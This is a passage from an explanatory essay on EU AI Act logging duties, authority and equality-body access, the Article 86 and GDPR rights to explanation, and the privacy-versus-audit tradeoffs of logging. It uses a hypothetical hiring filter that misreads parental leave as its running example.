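Under Article 21, a national authority can make a reasoned request for the documentation showing that a system conforms and for access to the logs under the provider's control. Deployers must cooperate with authorities too. Article 74 adds access to the training and test data. An authority can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and has exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. In the parental leave case, the authority could probably assess the filter without the source code if it had a working copy of the filter and the old applications.

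The applicant would more likely complain to an equality body than to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the AI Act. Under Article 77, as revised by the Omnibus, the equality body sends its request to the authority, which must grant access without undue delay and, where necessary, obtain the documents from the company. The request covers only information created or kept under the Act, so it will not recover details that a minimal log left out. If the documents are insufficient, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system. Testing may be more useful than access to documents, because a tester can submit two invented CVs that differ only in the parental leave.

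These steps take time. If the filter rejects the applicant in March, she complains in June, and the equality body's request reaches the employer in October, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the log.

The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers over the systems it supervises directly. It can order a company to retain all the data and documents the office considers necessary, enter business premises, copy records and question staff. It supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI built into very large online platforms. The office would therefore supervise a company that sold the hiring filter and built it on its own language model, while a small software firm that used somebody else's model would answer to a national authority.

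### What the applicant can learn

Article 86 gives a person the right to obtain from an AI system's deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers nearly all the uses in Annex III, but only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

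This right has formally applied since August 2026, as the Omnibus did not postpone it. But it covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the Omnibus did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether a rejected applicant can rely on the right yet.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, may give her a similar right, which covers significant decisions made solely by automated means. The Court of Justice of the EU explained that right in its February 2025 ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit check found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the check, did not want to disclose how the check worked.

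The Court required the company to explain to her, in terms she could understand, the procedure it had applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It could be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

An employer following this ruling might write: "The filter counted 32 months of experience and required 36. It left out your 12 months of parental leave. With those months, you would have passed." The applicant could dispute that explanation immediately. An employer with only the minimal log could not write it, because the log contains neither the 32 months nor the reason for the shortfall. In practice, the right to an explanation may therefore force companies to log more than Article 12 requires.

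In an opinion piece, AlgoSoc expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect because it is secondary to the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. It should mainly add coverage of decisions in which a person takes a real part, such as when a recruiter reads the filter's score and then rejects the applicant. Adding a nominal human step may not take a decision outside the GDPR, since the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily.

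BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. The explanation "your experience did not meet our requirements" would fail that test even though it is true.

### Privacy, secrecy and security

The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose and to delete it once that purpose has ended. A log of every CV would hold the work histories, and often the health or family details, of thousands of people who never got the job. Keeping only the 32 months, the threshold and the result would be far less intrusive, but then nobody could discover that the filter had misread parental leave, because that error happened before the filter produced the number.

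The employer can reduce the conflict by storing applications separately from the log, under coded identifiers, and allowing access only for investigations. It could also keep a random sample for longer than the rest. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but a company that wants to keep personal data for three years needs a reason that satisfies data protection law. Pending complaints and risks that show up only in a year's statistics are good reasons, but the possibility that the data might be useful one day is not enough.

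Testing for discrimination may require data that the employer would otherwise avoid, such as ethnic origin or disability. The Omnibus lets providers and deployers process such data only when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

Trade secrets limit an applicant's access to information more than an authority's. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court rejected a general rule in Austrian law that let companies refuse access whenever it would reveal a business secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in access. Authorities that obtain secrets under the AI Act must keep them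 confidential.

Detailed logs also create security risks. They attract thieves, and anyone who learns the exact rules can tailor an application to pass the filter. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technical association, the draft international standard allows third parties access only if they have permission and can guarantee confidentiality, secure storage and deletion. These conditions are sensible for an outside auditor, but a company that dislikes scrutiny could cite them to delay an audit.

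### Do standards help or invite box-ticking?

Article 12 alone gives an inspector little to check, because almost any log can be said to record relevant events. The draft standards would improve on this by requiring a provider to write down which hazardous situations it considered and justify its choice of events. An inspector could then ask why a hiring filter's list contains nothing on parental leave, and the provider would have to answer. Small firms would also benefit, because they could follow a published method instead of paying lawyers to guess what "appropriate" means. If logs had similar formats, a regulator could also compare several filters.

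However, all of this can be true of a record from which an auditor would learn little. The provider assesses the risks, selects the events to log, writes the instructions and, for a hiring filter, certifies its own compliance. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor. A provider that overlooks important risks could still produce a consistent file, with a logged event for every risk it did foresee, and that consistency would count in its favor under the standard. A presumption of conformity makes explicit in law an inference much like the one Edelman found judges drawing from employers' procedures, although this one can be rebutted.

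The drafts are more likely to produce good documentation than a good selection of events to log, because an inspector can check the provider's reasoning without testing any decisions. That is still an improvement on a duty with no content, provided that authorities use the documentation to decide what to test. Under the Act, an authority that finds a system to be a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights can order the provider to remove the risk, even if the system meets every requirement. But the authority has to discover the problem first, and the provider's choice of events largely determines whether the logs contain any sign of it.
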